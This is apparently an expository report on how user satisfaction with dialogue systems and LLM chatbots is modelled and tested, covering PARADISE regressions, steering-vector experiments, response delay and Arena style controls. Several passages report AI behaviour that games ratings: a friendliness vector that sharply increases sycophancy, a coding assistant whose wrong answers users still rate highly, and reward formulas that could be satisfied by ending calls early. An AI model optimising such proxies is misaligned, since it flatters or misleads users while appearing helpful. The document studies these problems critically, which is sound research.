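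Hajdinjak and Mihelič's most serious objection to how researchers applied PARADISE concerns correlated inputs. When two inputs rise and fall together, regression cannot easily separate their effects on satisfaction, and a small change in the data can move much of the weight from one to the other. They recommend removing one input from any pair with a correlation above 0.7. This makes the weights more stable, but anyone reading the formula has to remember that the remaining input also stands in for the one removed.

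Hajdinjak and Mihelič also question whether the questionnaire answers should be added into one score, drawing on an earlier critique by Hone and Graham. Adding them up makes sense only if the questions all measure the same thing, and whether users find the voice agreeable has little to do with whether they know what to say next. When Hajdinjak and Mihelič modelled each question separately, different inputs mattered for different questions, and for some questions the inputs accounted for less than 10% of the variation in answers.

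A further objection is that speech recognition in early systems was so poor that it could mask the effects of everything else. Two experiments on a spoken weather service removed its influence by having a hidden person interpret what users said. The hidden person also chose the replies in the first experiment, which had 76 users, while software chose them in the second, which had 68.

They also point out that earlier studies did not mention converting the satisfaction ratings to z-scores along with the inputs, and they advise converting predictions back to the original scale. This advice is sound but matters less than the other points, because the conversion changes how large an error looks as a percentage of the rating and leaves R² unchanged.

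The two weather experiments produced formulas with no inputs in common:

- First experiment: −0.69·N(replies that the information was unavailable) − 0.16·N(replies steering the user to available information), with an R² of 0.58.
- Second experiment: −0.30·N(share of system moves that checked earlier information) + 0.18·N(κ) − 0.23·N(time taken), with an R² of 0.26.

Both R² values were lower, at 0.44 and 0.18, before Hajdinjak and Mihelič removed about 10% of the data as outliers. Removing the conversations that fit worst usually improves the fit, but a live system has to handle such conversations too.

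Hajdinjak and Mihelič think the formulas differ mainly because the software steered users towards available information more consistently than the hidden person did, so missing information stopped bothering them. That is plausible, but chance could also explain some of the difference, since the inputs to both formulas were selected from more than twenty candidates. Either way, a developer who used the first experiment's formula to improve the second system would have worked on the wrong things.

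### Using the formula to train a system

Walker and colleagues suggested in 1997 that a formula of this kind could help a system choose what to do. They applied the weights to one part of a conversation, in which the agent has misheard the departure city and has to correct it. Agent A's method scored −0.28 and agent B's scored 0.45, so a system that could use either should use agent B's. The calculation assumes that the weights for whole conversations also hold for parts of them, which the researchers said still needed testing.

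Reinforcement learning can automate the choice of strategy. The system tries different strategies, scores each conversation from its log, and gradually favours the choices that lead to high scores. Walker trained the voice email agent this way in 2000, using 219 conversations and a PARADISE formula as the score.

Rieser and Lemon (2011), in *Learning and Evaluation of Dialogue Strategies for New Applications*, trained a system on simulated users, using a reward function estimated from people's ratings. They compared it with a system that imitated the average behaviour of human operators. With real users, the trained system earned almost 18 times as much reward, but users rated it only about 10% higher. The ratings are the better guide to the improvement, because the reward scale has no natural zero and the ratio of rewards is therefore hard to interpret.

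Training a system to maximise such a formula does not reward anything the formula leaves out. The 1997 email formula contains only recognition accuracy and the number of user turns, so a system could score well by ending the call after one clearly spoken word, even if the caller had heard no messages. The formula predicted satisfaction reasonably well in the original data because nearly everyone completed the task. Training can lower the completion rate and make the formula a worse predictor. A later section discusses this problem, known as over-optimisation.

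### Developers and a coding assistant

*Accuracy and Satisfaction in Multi-Turn LLM Dialogues for NFR Assessment* (Pourghasemi Fatideh, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) used PARADISE to study programmers working with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. The programmers had to judge whether a medical-records system met requirements taken from HIPAA, the US health privacy law, such as having procedures for creating passwords. The researchers recruited 49 programmers and, after removing low-quality responses, kept 34 conversations with 406 turns.

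For each requirement, participants rated how far they agreed with the assistant's verdict, its reasoning and the code location it identified. The average ratings were 3.27, 3.31 and 3.34 on a four-point scale where 3 means "agree". Measured against correct answers that two experts had worked out separately, the assistant's F1 score was 0.38 for the verdicts, 0.52 for the reasoning and 0.20 for the code locations.

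F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision (how much of what the assistant gave was right) with recall (how much of the right answer it gave). For the reasoning, F1 measures similarity to the experts' text, so 0.52 does not mean that 52% of the reasoning was correct. For code locations, F1 is higher than both precision (0.15) and recall (0.14), which cannot happen if all three are averages over the same items. All three are low, though, so the conclusion that the assistant usually pointed to the wrong code still holds.

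In one case, the assistant answered the password requirement by citing code for resetting passwords, and the participant strongly agreed. The answer was wrong but close enough to look right to someone who did not check.

To find out what predicted satisfaction, the researchers began with about 30 inputs that varied between conversations. Where two had a correlation above 0.7, they dropped the one less clearly related to satisfaction, which left 21. They then applied backward elimination to 32 conversations. This procedure fits a regression with every input, removes the one with the highest p-value, fits the regression again, and repeats until every remaining input has a p-value below 0.05. Three inputs survived:

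N(satisfaction) = −0.583·N(words per response) − 0.485·N(information-giving turns) + 0.422·N(proactive turns)

Proactive turns are those in which the assistant took the initiative. Satisfaction had a standard deviation of 3.65 points, and response length had a standard deviation of 105 words. So when responses averaged 105 words longer, satisfaction was about 2.1 points lower, with the other two inputs held constant.

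### Too many inputs, too few conversations

With 32 conversations and 21 inputs, a regression will fit well whatever the inputs are. The R² was 0.73, and random numbers as inputs would have given 0.68 on average, which is the number of inputs divided by one less than the number of conversations (21/31).

The usual correction is adjusted R², which allows for the number of inputs, k, and the number of conversations, n:

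adjusted R² = 1 − (1 − R²) × (n − 1) / (n − k − 1)

| Inputs left in the regression | R² | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | 0.73 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| 3 | about 0.37 | about 0.30 |

The figures for three inputs follow from the R² with four inputs and the p-value of the last one removed. In the second row, adjusted R² rises from 0.16 to 0.54, even though the ten inputs are a subset of the 21 and so cannot account for more of the variation than all 21 do. It rises because the correction covers only the inputs that remain, not the 11 that the researchers tried and discarded. Selecting inputs this way causes overfitting, because the search keeps whichever inputs happen to match the ratings in this sample.

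The final R² of 0.37 should be discounted similarly. Even if all 21 inputs were random and unrelated to one another, the three that correlated best with satisfaction by chance would have a combined R² of about 0.3.

The p-values of the three remaining inputs (0.002, 0.006 and 0.015) are also too low, because the calculation assumes that the researchers chose those inputs in advance. Among 21 random inputs, about one would pass the 0.05 threshold by chance. A common correction is to divide the threshold by the number of inputs tried, which gives 0.0024. Only response length, with a p-value of 0.002, would narrowly pass.

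Backward elimination can make predictions more accurate by removing useless inputs, as Hajdinjak and Mihelič note, and a formula with three inputs is easier to understand than one with 21. But a fair test of the predictions has to include the elimination. The researcher would set aside a few conversations, run the whole elimination on the rest, predict satisfaction for those set aside, and repeat this until every conversation had been set aside once. If different inputs remained each time, that would suggest the selection was unreliable.

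A few unusual conversations may also have had a large influence on the results. Of the assistant's 36 proactive turns across the 34 conversations, 12 were in a single conversation, which put it five standard deviations above the mean. The conversation with the longest average response, at 548 words, was four standard deviations above the mean. If these conversations were among the 32 in the regression, either one could have largely determined a coefficient.

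### What the three inputs mean

Pourghasemi Fatideh and colleagues summarise the result as advice to be concise, be proactive and avoid dumping information. The advice about information is the least secure. The number of information-giving turns had a correlation of 0.98 with the total number of turns, because nearly every turn gave some information. The researchers removed the total and kept the number of information-giving turns, but their effects can hardly be separated in these data. The coefficient may only mean that people were less satisfied after long conversations. The *share* of turns that gave information was the second input eliminated, with a p-value of 0.80, which supports this reading.

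Long conversations do not necessarily cause dissatisfaction either. A programmer who gets a poor answer will probably ask again, in which case the poor answer causes both the extra turns and the low rating. Telling the assistant to finish sooner would not help that programmer.

The result on response length has better statistical support, but it appears to conflict with PRISM, where people gave longer replies higher scores. The two results may be compatible if people like extra detail only up to a point, since the PRISM models had instructions to stay under 50 words and Copilot's responses averaged 129. The difference may also come from the rating tasks, because PRISM participants compared replies to a single prompt, while the programmers rated a whole working session afterwards.

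Task success was the last input to be eliminated, with a p-value of 0.134. The regression cannot support Pourghasemi Fatideh and colleagues' conclusion that whether the system was right did not predict satisfaction. Removing task success lowered R² by about 0.05, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28 once the other three inputs are held constant. A real relationship of that size would often fail to reach significance with 32 conversations. The task success measure is also puzzling, because its values went up to 1.80 and kappa cannot exceed 1.

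The comparison of ratings with expert answers is better evidence that satisfaction and accuracy had diverged, because it does not depend on the regression. It also suggests that they diverged because users can't mark the assistant down for mistakes they don't notice. Someone who phones for a train time will soon find out if it was wrong, but a programmer who asks whether 148 legal requirements are met somewhere in a large codebase may never find out that the answer was wrong.

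The researchers therefore warn, "Do not optimize an agent against this function." They expect this would make inaccurate answers more convincing but no more accurate. The formula has no penalty for wrong answers, and its score keeps rising as responses get shorter, although no conversation in the study averaged fewer than 51 words per response.

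## Experiments that set the control directly

Programmers in the GitHub Copilot study were less satisfied after longer responses, but those data do not establish whether shorter responses would have satisfied them more. Testing that requires setting the length directly and comparing the ratings. Researchers have run such experiments with several controls, including how often a chatbot asks questions, how friendly it is and how quickly it replies.

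### Why random assignment works

Suppose that ratings follow

rating = a + b × setting + everything else

where b is the effect of the setting, and "everything else" includes the user's leniency, their mood and the difficulty of the question. A regression on the setting alone gives a slope that is, on average,

b + covariance(setting, everything else) / variance(setting)

If users choose their own setting, the second term can be large. Suppose half choose a warmth of 1 and half choose −1, and those who choose 1 would give any answer 10 points more. The second term is then 5, so the regression overstates the effect of warmth by 5 points per unit. If a random number generator picks the setting instead, the covariance is zero on average. This holds for leniency and for causes nobody thought to record. The developer can then treat the slope as the gain from changing the setting.

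Chance still leaves some covariance in any one experiment, but it shrinks as more people take part. If people's scores have a standard deviation of 20 points and 400 people try each setting, the estimated difference in mean score between two settings has a standard error of 20 × √(2/400), or 1.4 points. An experiment of that size will usually detect a true difference of 4 points.

The developer also has to decide whether to randomise messages or people. Drawing a new setting for each message is efficient, because each user's ratings of one setting can be compared with the same user's ratings of another. But someone whose chatbot keeps switching between warm and curt never gets used to either. To measure the effect of long use, the developer has to keep each person on one setting. People may then drop out unevenly. If everyone who dislikes the curt version quits, the ratings from those who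 remain will make it look better than it is.

### Checking what the control changes

Random assignment shows what happens to ratings when a developer turns a dial, but the dial may not do what its label says. Steering vectors are a good example. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, called activations. A steering vector is another such list, which the developer adds to the activations while the model is writing:

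new activations = old activations + λ × steering vector

The multiplier λ sets the strength, and a negative λ pushes the model in the opposite direction.

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, tried this with 50 behaviours on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and had GPT-4.1 score the results. For most behaviours, the trait grew stronger as the multiplier increased, but weakened after a peak. The answers also drifted off topic, with an average relevance of 44 out of 100, compared with 79 when the researchers instead told the same model how to behave.

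Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026) found similar problems with human readers in *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*. They steered a model towards six emotions at eight strengths, and 190 people rated the texts from 0 to 7. Between the lowest and highest strengths, perceived disgust rose from 0.75 to 4.86 and fear from 0.85 to 4.80, but surprise fell from 1.47 to 1.18, so a control for surprise would not have worked. An automatic classifier found that steering towards anger increased disgust more than anger, so the "anger" label was partly wrong. Strong steering also made texts harder to understand, although strengths of around 0.15 kept them readable. If ratings fell at high strengths, a developer who had not measured comprehensibility might wrongly conclude that people dislike emotional answers.

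An average can also hide answers that moved the wrong way. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports the share of inputs on which steering reduces the intended behaviour. If that share is large, a weak effect on ratings may mean only that the control is unreliable.

### Four controls on a chit-chat model

In *What makes a good conversation?* (2019), See, Roller and colleagues varied repetition, specificity, relatedness and question-asking in a small chatbot. The chatbot and a crowdworker each received a short made-up biography and had a getting-to-know-you conversation.

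The researchers used two kinds of control. In conditional training, they labelled each reply in the training data with its level of an attribute, such as how rare its words were, and trained the model to write replies that matched a given label. They could then choose the label when the model was in use. Weighted decoding needs no training. While the model writes, it adds a bonus or penalty to the score of each possible next word:

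score = log probability of the word + weight × feature of the word

For specificity, the feature is the word's rarity. Conditional training mostly produced sensible text but sometimes failed to learn the attribute, as with relatedness. Weighted decoding can force almost any attribute into the text, but large weights produce nonsense.

See and colleagues tested 28 chatbot configurations, each with over 100 crowdworkers. After six turns of conversation, the workers answered eight questions, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4, such as how engaging the chatbot was and how well it listened. The researchers then adjusted the scores to account for harsh and lenient workers.

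Reducing repetition helped most. In the original model's messages, 47% of word pairs repeated a pair from its earlier messages, compared with 5% in human conversations. Cutting this to below 1% raised engagingness from 2.29 to 2.82 and improved every other rating. Human partners scored 3.04 for engagingness. All later tests included this change.

Specificity helped only up to a point:

| Weight on rare words | Average word rarity (0 to 1) | Engagingness | Making sense |
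|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.11 | 2.41 | 3.28 |
| −4 | 0.15 | 2.76 | 3.52 |
| 0 | 0.18 | 2.82 | 3.58 |
| 4 | 0.21 | 2.96 | 3.54 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 2.91 | 3.41 |
| 8 | 0.40 | 2.39 | 2.87 |

A straight line through the six engagingness scores slopes slightly upwards, with an R² of 0.08. A developer who followed it would choose a weight of 8, the worst setting in the table. The score clearly collapses at 8, but the exact peak is uncertain because each score has an uncertainty of about 0.1 and the scores at weights of 0, 4 and 6 are within 0.14 of one another.

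The best rate of question-asking depended on the rating. Engagingness was highest, at 2.99, when 66% of the chatbot's messages contained a question, but workers thought it listened best at 49%. When nearly every message contained a question, engagingness fell to 2.74, but only 12% of the workers who chatted with that version said it asked too much. Comparing ratings between groups can therefore reveal a drawback that few users would mention if asked.

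The relatedness control produced no gain. After reading 100 sample replies themselves, See and colleagues judged that a weight of 5 made the chatbot less likely to ignore its partner, but crowdworkers rated that version a slightly worse listener than the one with no relatedness control. They also thought it made less sense, scoring it 3.41 instead of 3.70, possibly because it used rarer words.

Some controls changed more than one attribute. When See and colleagues used conditional training to raise specificity from its lowest to its highest level, the share of messages with a question fell from 49% to 9%. The change in ratings therefore combines the effects of rarer words and fewer questions. This combined effect is relevant to a developer who plans to use the same control, but it may not apply to other ways of making answers specific. For example, weighted decoding at a weight of 4 produced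 words about as rare as conditional training at its second-highest tested level, but 46% of messages contained a question, compared with 17% with conditional training.

The rating method also affected the conclusions. On the four-point scale, the more specific versions were rated barely more interesting. But when other workers compared two conversations side by side, they found the version with a weight of 4 more interesting than the one without specificity control 76% of the time. See and colleagues suspect that workers using the scale were partly rating the task, which was the same for every version.

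The most engaging version, which combined less repetition with more questions, matched the winner of a recent chatbot competition, even though the winner was trained on about 12 times as much data. The researchers did not test specificity and question-asking together, so the experiment cannot show whether their benefits add up. They also measured only a first conversation of six turns.

### A friendliness control over four weeks

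In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when people keep using the same setting. They built a steering vector for "relationship-seeking" behaviour, which includes humour, displays of emotion, claims of lived experience and signs of personal interest in the user.

The researchers trained the vector on 15,896 examples, each containing a relationship-seeking reply and a relationship-avoiding one. They adjusted the vector so that adding it to the activations of Llama-3.1-70B, a mid-sized open model, made the relationship-seeking reply more likely, and subtracting it made the relationship-avoiding reply more likely. In the main trials, the vector's multiplier, λ, was −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. The model was cold and formal at −1, behaved as usual at 0, and was friendliest at 1.

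The trials used steering instead of a written instruction to be friendly, which would have been simpler, because users can override written instructions. In simulated conversations, a user asked the model halfway through to change its style. Models following written instructions shifted by 3.9 to 4.5 points on a 10-point scale of relationship-seeking, while the steered model shifted by less than 0.25. However, this test used multipliers of ±1.5, which are stronger than those in the trials. The model at λ = 0 was easy to override, so the main analysis compares the two positive settings with the two negative ones.

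Before the trials, 297 people in a calibration study read and held conversations at various multipliers (λ), then rated them on scales such as cold to warm, tool to friend, and incoherent to coherent. Perceived relationship-seeking rose steadily with λ, while coherence showed no significant linear trend. Kirk and colleagues also ran the model on 12 standard tests of abilities such as mathematics and coding. Most scores stayed within 2–5% of the unsteered model's for λ between −1 and 1 but got worse at ±1.5, so the trials stopped at ±1.

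Raising λ also increased sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5. Any effect of λ on ratings therefore includes the effect of more sycophancy. A developer who wanted friendliness without sycophancy would need a different vector, and could not assume that people would like the resulting model as much.

The main trial recruited 2,028 UK adults, chosen to match the census on age, gender and race. Of these, 1,996 started using the chatbot, talking to it for 5–10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Each person kept the same λ throughout, with about 400 people at each setting. Kirk and colleagues also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters or UK politics, and to use a chatbot with or without a memory of earlier conversations. After each conversation, participants rated how engaging, likeable and helpful the chatbot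 was from 0 to 100. About 91% of those who started reached the final session, and the dropout rate did not differ between settings.

A second trial gave 1,506 other people a single session and surveyed them again a month later. Like the first trial, it assigned λ at random, but the researchers did not randomly assign people to one trial or the other.

### A regression with a curve and a clock

Leaving out the terms for topic and memory, the regression for the daily ratings was

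rating = b₀ + b₁λ + b₂λ² + b₃λ³ + b₄t + b₅λt + person's offset + person's trend × t + error

where t is the session number. The offset is the mixed-effects term for harsh and lenient raters described earlier, and the trend allows each person's ratings to drift up or down at their own rate.

The squared and cubed terms let the predicted rating rise and then fall as λ increases, and let the two ends of the curve have different shapes. The term b₄ captures any general drift in ratings over the month, and b₅ captures any change in the effect of λ, since each extra session adds b₅ to the slope.

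For engagingness, b₁ was positive while b₂ and b₃ were negative, so the curve rises and then falls, with a peak at about λ = 0.5. But a curve with three terms in λ can fit almost any pattern across five settings. The trial also tested nothing between 0 and 0.5 or between 0.5 and 1, so the true peak could be some way from 0.5. A later section explains how to find the best point on a curve like this.

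The effects below are the average over the two relationship-seeking settings minus the average over the two relationship-avoiding ones, on scales from 0 to 100:

| Outcome | Difference in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.40 | 5.35 to 9.45 |
| Likeable | +5.44 | 3.42 to 7.46 |
| Helpful | +0.22 | −1.85 to 2.29 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.83 | 3.20 to 8.46 |

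People enjoyed the friendlier chatbot more but did not find it more helpful. A developer who collected only one overall rating could not have distinguished enjoyment from helpfulness.

The friendly versions' advantage in engagingness also shrank, from 11 points in the first session to 4 by the twentieth. Their ratings fell by 0.17 points per session, while the cold versions' ratings rose by 0.19, so the gap closed by 0.36 points per session, or about 7 points over the month. Slightly more than half of the change came from the cold versions improving. A developer who rejected them after a one-day test would have missed that improvement.

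Attachment moved in the opposite direction. Each Friday, participants rated how sad they felt that the week's conversations were over. People with a friendly chatbot were 6 points sadder on average. Sadness grew in every group over the month, and faster at higher λ. Most of the growth came in the final week, when people were about to lose access, so it may partly reflect the study ending. Participants also felt less understood by the chatbot as the month went on.

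The friendly settings did not improve psychosocial health over the month. They changed emotional health by 0.00 standard deviations (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05) and social health by 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10), so any benefit was small at best.

A month after a single session, λ had no detectable effect on people's interest in AI companionship. This fits an effect that builds up with use. But people in the four-week trial answered just after their last conversation, while those who had only one session had not used the chatbot for a month, so recency could explain some of the difference.

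### What a predictor learns from first impressions

If a developer had run only the first session of this trial and fitted a straight line to the ratings, the line would be a fair estimate of the average effect of friendliness in a first conversation, because friendliness was assigned at random. But it would mislead anyone designing a chatbot for daily use.

The predictor would estimate that moving from the cold settings to the friendly ones adds 11 points, but only 4 points remained by session 20. More first-session ratings would make the estimate more precise but no closer to 4. If a developer was weighing friendliness against something with a lasting benefit, such as accuracy, this error could change the decision. Kirk and colleagues make a similar point about training, since developers typically train models on preferences from single interactions.

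The prediction would also have the wrong shape. Like the warmth line, it would be highest at the maximum setting, here λ = 1, but people preferred 0.5. Adding squared and cubed terms fixes only the shape, so the predictor also needs session number to fix the size. It also needs ratings from people who have used the same setting for weeks.

Because b₅ is negative for engagingness, the curve tilts down to the right with each session, and its peak moves towards lower values of λ. The best setting for a returning user may therefore be less friendly than the best one for a newcomer. The regression lets the slope change over time but not the curvature, so it gives only a rough estimate of how far the peak moves. It also gives no basis for predicting beyond the month. At the same rate, the remaining 4 points would disappear in about 11 more sessions, but people's ratings may stop changing before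 then.

Ratings can also change as people keep using a system, even if the control has no effect. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 992 people to one of three chatbots for five daily conversations about relationships. One chatbot had no prior information about the user, one had access to earlier conversations, and one had a summary of the user's survey answers. Perceptions of the chatbot's competence and usefulness depended more on repeated use than on personalisation. A developer who switched on memory on the third day and compared ratings before and after could therefore mistake the effect of repeated use for an effect of memory. Including a comparison group without personalisation guards against this mistake.

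### Response delay

Delay is a useful control to study because a developer can change it without changing the answer. Ordinary logs are poor evidence of its effect on ratings because hard questions tend to get long answers, which take longer to write, and the models that think longest before replying are often the strongest.

In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues randomly assigned 240 people to wait 2, 9 or 20 seconds for the first word of each reply from GPT-4o. The software held back the finished text until the time was up and then showed it at a fixed speed. After three writing or advice tasks, people rated the replies from 1 to 7:

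| Delay before first word | Thoughtful | Useful |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 5.76 | 6.19 |
| 9 seconds | 6.09 | 6.44 |
| 20 seconds | 6.11 | not significantly different from either |

Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, 31% took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing. Ratings of clarity, relevance, understanding and trustworthiness did not change detectably, and neither did the number of prompts people sent.

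The evidence is weaker for usefulness than for thoughtfulness. Tan and colleagues tested seven ratings, so a cautious threshold for each is 0.05/7, or about 0.007. The p-value was 0.007 for thoughtfulness and 0.028 for usefulness. They also excluded 63 people whose typical delay exceeded the assigned delay by more than 20%. That limit was 0.4 seconds over in the 2-second group and 4 seconds over in the 20-second group, so it probably removed more people from the fastest group. Dropping people after random assignment can make the groups differ, for example in the quality of their internet connections.

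A much larger effect appeared on compar:IA, a French government website where visitors compare two anonymous chatbots. From March 2026, when a model had already answered the same opening prompt, the site randomly either generated a new answer, which appeared as the model wrote it, or showed a stored answer all at once. In *Worth the Wait?*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) found that showing a stored answer all at once lowered its chance of winning by 25.8 percentage points, excluding ties. The standard error was 4.4 points, so the true effect is probably between 17 and 34 points.

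The site had shown 265 texts both gradually and all at once. These texts won 57% of their votes when they appeared gradually and 29% when they appeared at once, so differences in wording don't explain the gap. Voters also called the instant version superficial or incorrect more often. The site's designers had expected faster answers to have an advantage.

A predictor that uses only the text cannot account for this, because the same text gets different votes. It would treat the difference as noise or, if the site stored some models' answers more often than others', as a difference in quality. Recording how each answer appeared and using that as an input would avoid the problem.

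This does not mean that developers should slow their chatbots down. Chen and colleagues also looked at 324,029 conversations in which heavy traffic had slowed some answers. The delays were not randomly assigned, but their cause was unrelated to the visitor. Slower answers did not detectably win more votes, and the data rule out a gain of more than about 1.4 points for each doubling of the wait. This may be compatible with the results of Tan and colleagues, who varied only the pause before the first word and asked for ratings rather than a choice between two answers.

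Each doubling of the wait for an answer in the first exchange made visitors 1.3 percentage points less likely to ask a second question. Votes cannot measure this effect when both answers are slow, because a vote only compares one answer with the other.

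## Which features of an answer raise its rating

A vote records which of two answers a person preferred, but not what they liked about it. Regression on many votes can suggest an explanation, because answers differ in length, layout, accuracy and much else. Most such regressions start from the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model one number for its strength:

P(A beats B) = logistic(strength of A − strength of B)

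The logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), turns a gap in strength x, measured in logits, into a probability of winning. Equal strengths give 50%, a gap of 0.4 gives 60% and a gap of 1 gives 73%. Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. Gaps add up, so if A beats B in 60% of votes and B beats C in 60%, the model predicts that A would beat C in 69%, even if nobody has compared them.

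A feature of the answers enters as one more term:

P(A beats B) = logistic(strength of A − strength of B + β × (feature of A − feature of B))

With several features, each has its own β. If β for length is 0.25 per standard deviation of the difference in length, an answer that is one standard deviation longer wins 56% of votes between equally strong models.

### Ranking models as if their style were the same

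After estimating β, a developer can rank the models by strength alone, meaning by which would win if both answers were equally long. Suppose A beats B in 60% of votes, a gap of 0.41 logits, and A's answers are typically one standard deviation longer. Length accounts for 0.25 logits of the gap, and the remaining 0.16 corresponds to a win rate of 54%.

Length-controlled AlpacaEval introduced a correction of this kind in 2024 for a benchmark on which a language model picks the better answer. Later that year, LMSYS, the research group that then ran Chatbot Arena, applied one to people's votes in *Does style matter?* That correction accounted for length and the numbers of headers, lists and bold phrases.

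AlpacaEval divides the difference in length between two answers by its standard deviation and applies a function (tanh) that levels off, so a huge difference counts for little more than a large one. LMSYS instead divides the difference by the combined length of the two answers, so an extra 20 tokens (words or parts of words) count for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520.

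In LMSYS's analysis, length had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, because answers with lists also tend to be long. After correcting for length and formatting, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th in the ranking and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

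Each model's strength already includes the effect of its average answer length, so β is estimated mainly from prompts where a model wrote more or less than usual. The correction then applies β to differences in average length between models, which works only if voters respond to both kinds of difference in the same way.

LMSYS also warned that a single factor may make an answer both better and longer. It gave the example of step-by-step reasoning, which lengthens an answer and makes it more likely to be right. The correction would then remove some of the credit for being right.

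Arena still ranks models using Bradley–Terry with inputs for style, according to its *FAQ*, and the code is public in LMArena's *Arena-Rank*. In 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added inputs for emoji and for how positive or negative an answer sounds. In August 2025, Arena went back to Bradley–Terry without style inputs as the default for search models, after noticing that style had different effects for those models, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*.

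Arena now uses the same method to correct for biases unrelated to style. Since March 2026, it has turned 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons between two random models. In these votes, people favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had been talking to. In May 2026, Arena added an input for each bias. Correcting for position is uncontroversial because position is not a reason to want an answer, but correcting for length is harder to justify because some people do want longer answers.

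### What PRISM participants rewarded

Chen and colleagues estimated the effects of twelve text features on PRISM's ratings. Their regression is

rating = conversation's own intercept + Σ (β × feature) + effect of the model + effect of position + error

The conversation's intercept accounts for whatever the replies to one prompt have in common, so each β describes differences between replies that the same person rated side by side.

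| Feature (one standard deviation more) | Change in rating, in points |
|---|---|
| Length | +5.56 |
| Similarity in meaning to the prompt | +3.69 |
| Refusals and "as an AI" disclaimers | −2.14 |
| Lists and headings | +1.93 |
| Coherence | +1.58 |
| Numbers and names per 100 words | −0.51 |
| Warnings and caveats | +0.05 |

Coherence here means having no obvious defects, such as repetition or stopping mid-sentence. A cap on length cut off 12.9% of the replies mid-sentence. Stock praise, such as "great question", made almost no difference to the rating (+0.09). A later section discusses subtler forms of flattery.

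Adding these features to model and position as predictors raised R² within conversations only from 0.195 to 0.256. Most of the variation remains unexplained, partly because single ratings are noisy and partly because the features are crude and don't measure whether a reply is correct.

The association with length was also weaker in later turns, where participants chose between two replies from the same model. In those turns, each additional standard deviation of length was associated with a rating 1.84 points higher. Some of the larger figure may reflect other differences between models' replies that were correlated with length. But two replies from the same model also tended to be similar, so participants may have given them closer scores.

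Chen and colleagues then tested whether knowing something about a person helps predict which of two replies they will prefer. Their baseline, a single linear model for everyone, correctly predicted the preferred reply in 65.8% of held-out pairs.

| Change to the predictor | Change in accuracy, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Add the person's requests for style or length in other conversations | +0.13 | 0.02 to 0.24 |
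| Add the person's liking for particular models | +0.13 | −0.04 to 0.30 |
| Add feature weights fitted to the person's other ratings | −0.02 | −0.18 to 0.14 |
| Add what the person said mattered to them | −0.23 | −0.45 to 0.00 |
| Add demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 | −0.85 to −0.26 |
| Replace the linear model with a more flexible one, still the same for everybody | +1.11 | 0.73 to 1.52 |

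Personal information can make predictions worse because the regression must estimate many more coefficients, and the errors in these can outweigh the benefit. The intervals don't account for having tried a dozen sources, so even the gain of 0.13 from people's requests could be due to chance. The flexible model's gain is much less likely to be due to chance. This model combines many small decision trees, which can represent curves and interactions that a linear model misses.

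### A choice model for Arena votes

Fradkin and colleagues measured accuracy as well as style. They fitted a choice model with 200 parameters to 115,396 Arena votes and kept another 12,921 for testing. It assumes that a user attaches a value to each answer:

value = model's own effect + Σ (user's taste × feature) − user's weight on accuracy × cost of errors + chance

The model also includes a small term for position. The user picks the answer with the higher value, or "both bad" if neither is good enough. The model extends Bradley–Terry by letting the weights vary with the prompt and between users. For most features, the researchers assumed that tastes follow a bell curve and estimated its mean and standard deviation.

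GLM 5.2, an open-weight language model, scored each answer's accuracy from 0 to 10. The researchers estimated separately how much each step down the scale lowered an answer's rating, requiring only that a lower accuracy score never raise it. A second AI judge, Claude Opus 4.8, put an estimated 81% of answers in the same band (low, middle or high) as GLM 5.2, but it agreed on only 46% of the answers GLM 5.2 had put in the middle band.

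Accuracy mattered most, especially at the bottom of the scale. For a user with average tastes and an average prompt, an answer scoring 7 for accuracy beats one scoring 3 in 73% of votes, while a perfect answer beats one scoring 7 in only 57%. One standard deviation of extra length gives a win rate of 60%, so the fitted model predicts that an answer scoring 7 would narrowly beat a perfect one that was shorter by that amount.

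The estimates for style show how much tastes differ:

| Feature | Average effect, in logits | Standard deviation between users | Share of users who like it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length (per standard deviation) | 0.39 | 0.30 | 91% |
| Table | 0.16 | 0.78 | 58% |
| Emoji | 0.10 | 0.99 | 54% |
| Link | −0.06 | 1.5 | 48% |
| Tentative wording | −0.10 | 0.30 | 37% |

An average effect near zero can hide strong opposing preferences. By these estimates, links make almost no difference to ratings on average, but a typical user strongly likes or dislikes them.

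Fradkin and colleagues treated every vote as if it came from a different person and inferred the spread of tastes from the overall pattern of votes. For example, if some people hate links and others love them, "both bad" votes should be more common when both answers contain links. But the same pattern would appear if everyone wanted links for some questions and not for others, or disliked only broken ones. The inputs describing the prompt capture only some of this variation. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate lasting differences between users from changes in one user's tastes between votes.

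### How well the choice model predicts new votes

The held-out votes show how much each part of the model contributes. The percentages below follow from the log-likelihoods that Fradkin and colleagues report. Each is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the predictor gave to voters' actual choices, with a tie counting as half a vote for each answer.

| Predictor | Typical probability given to the actual vote |
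|---|---|
| Overall shares of votes only | 36% |
| Which models wrote the answers | 37% |
| Also style and accuracy, with the same weights for everyone | 39% |
| Also weights that vary with the prompt and between users | 40% |

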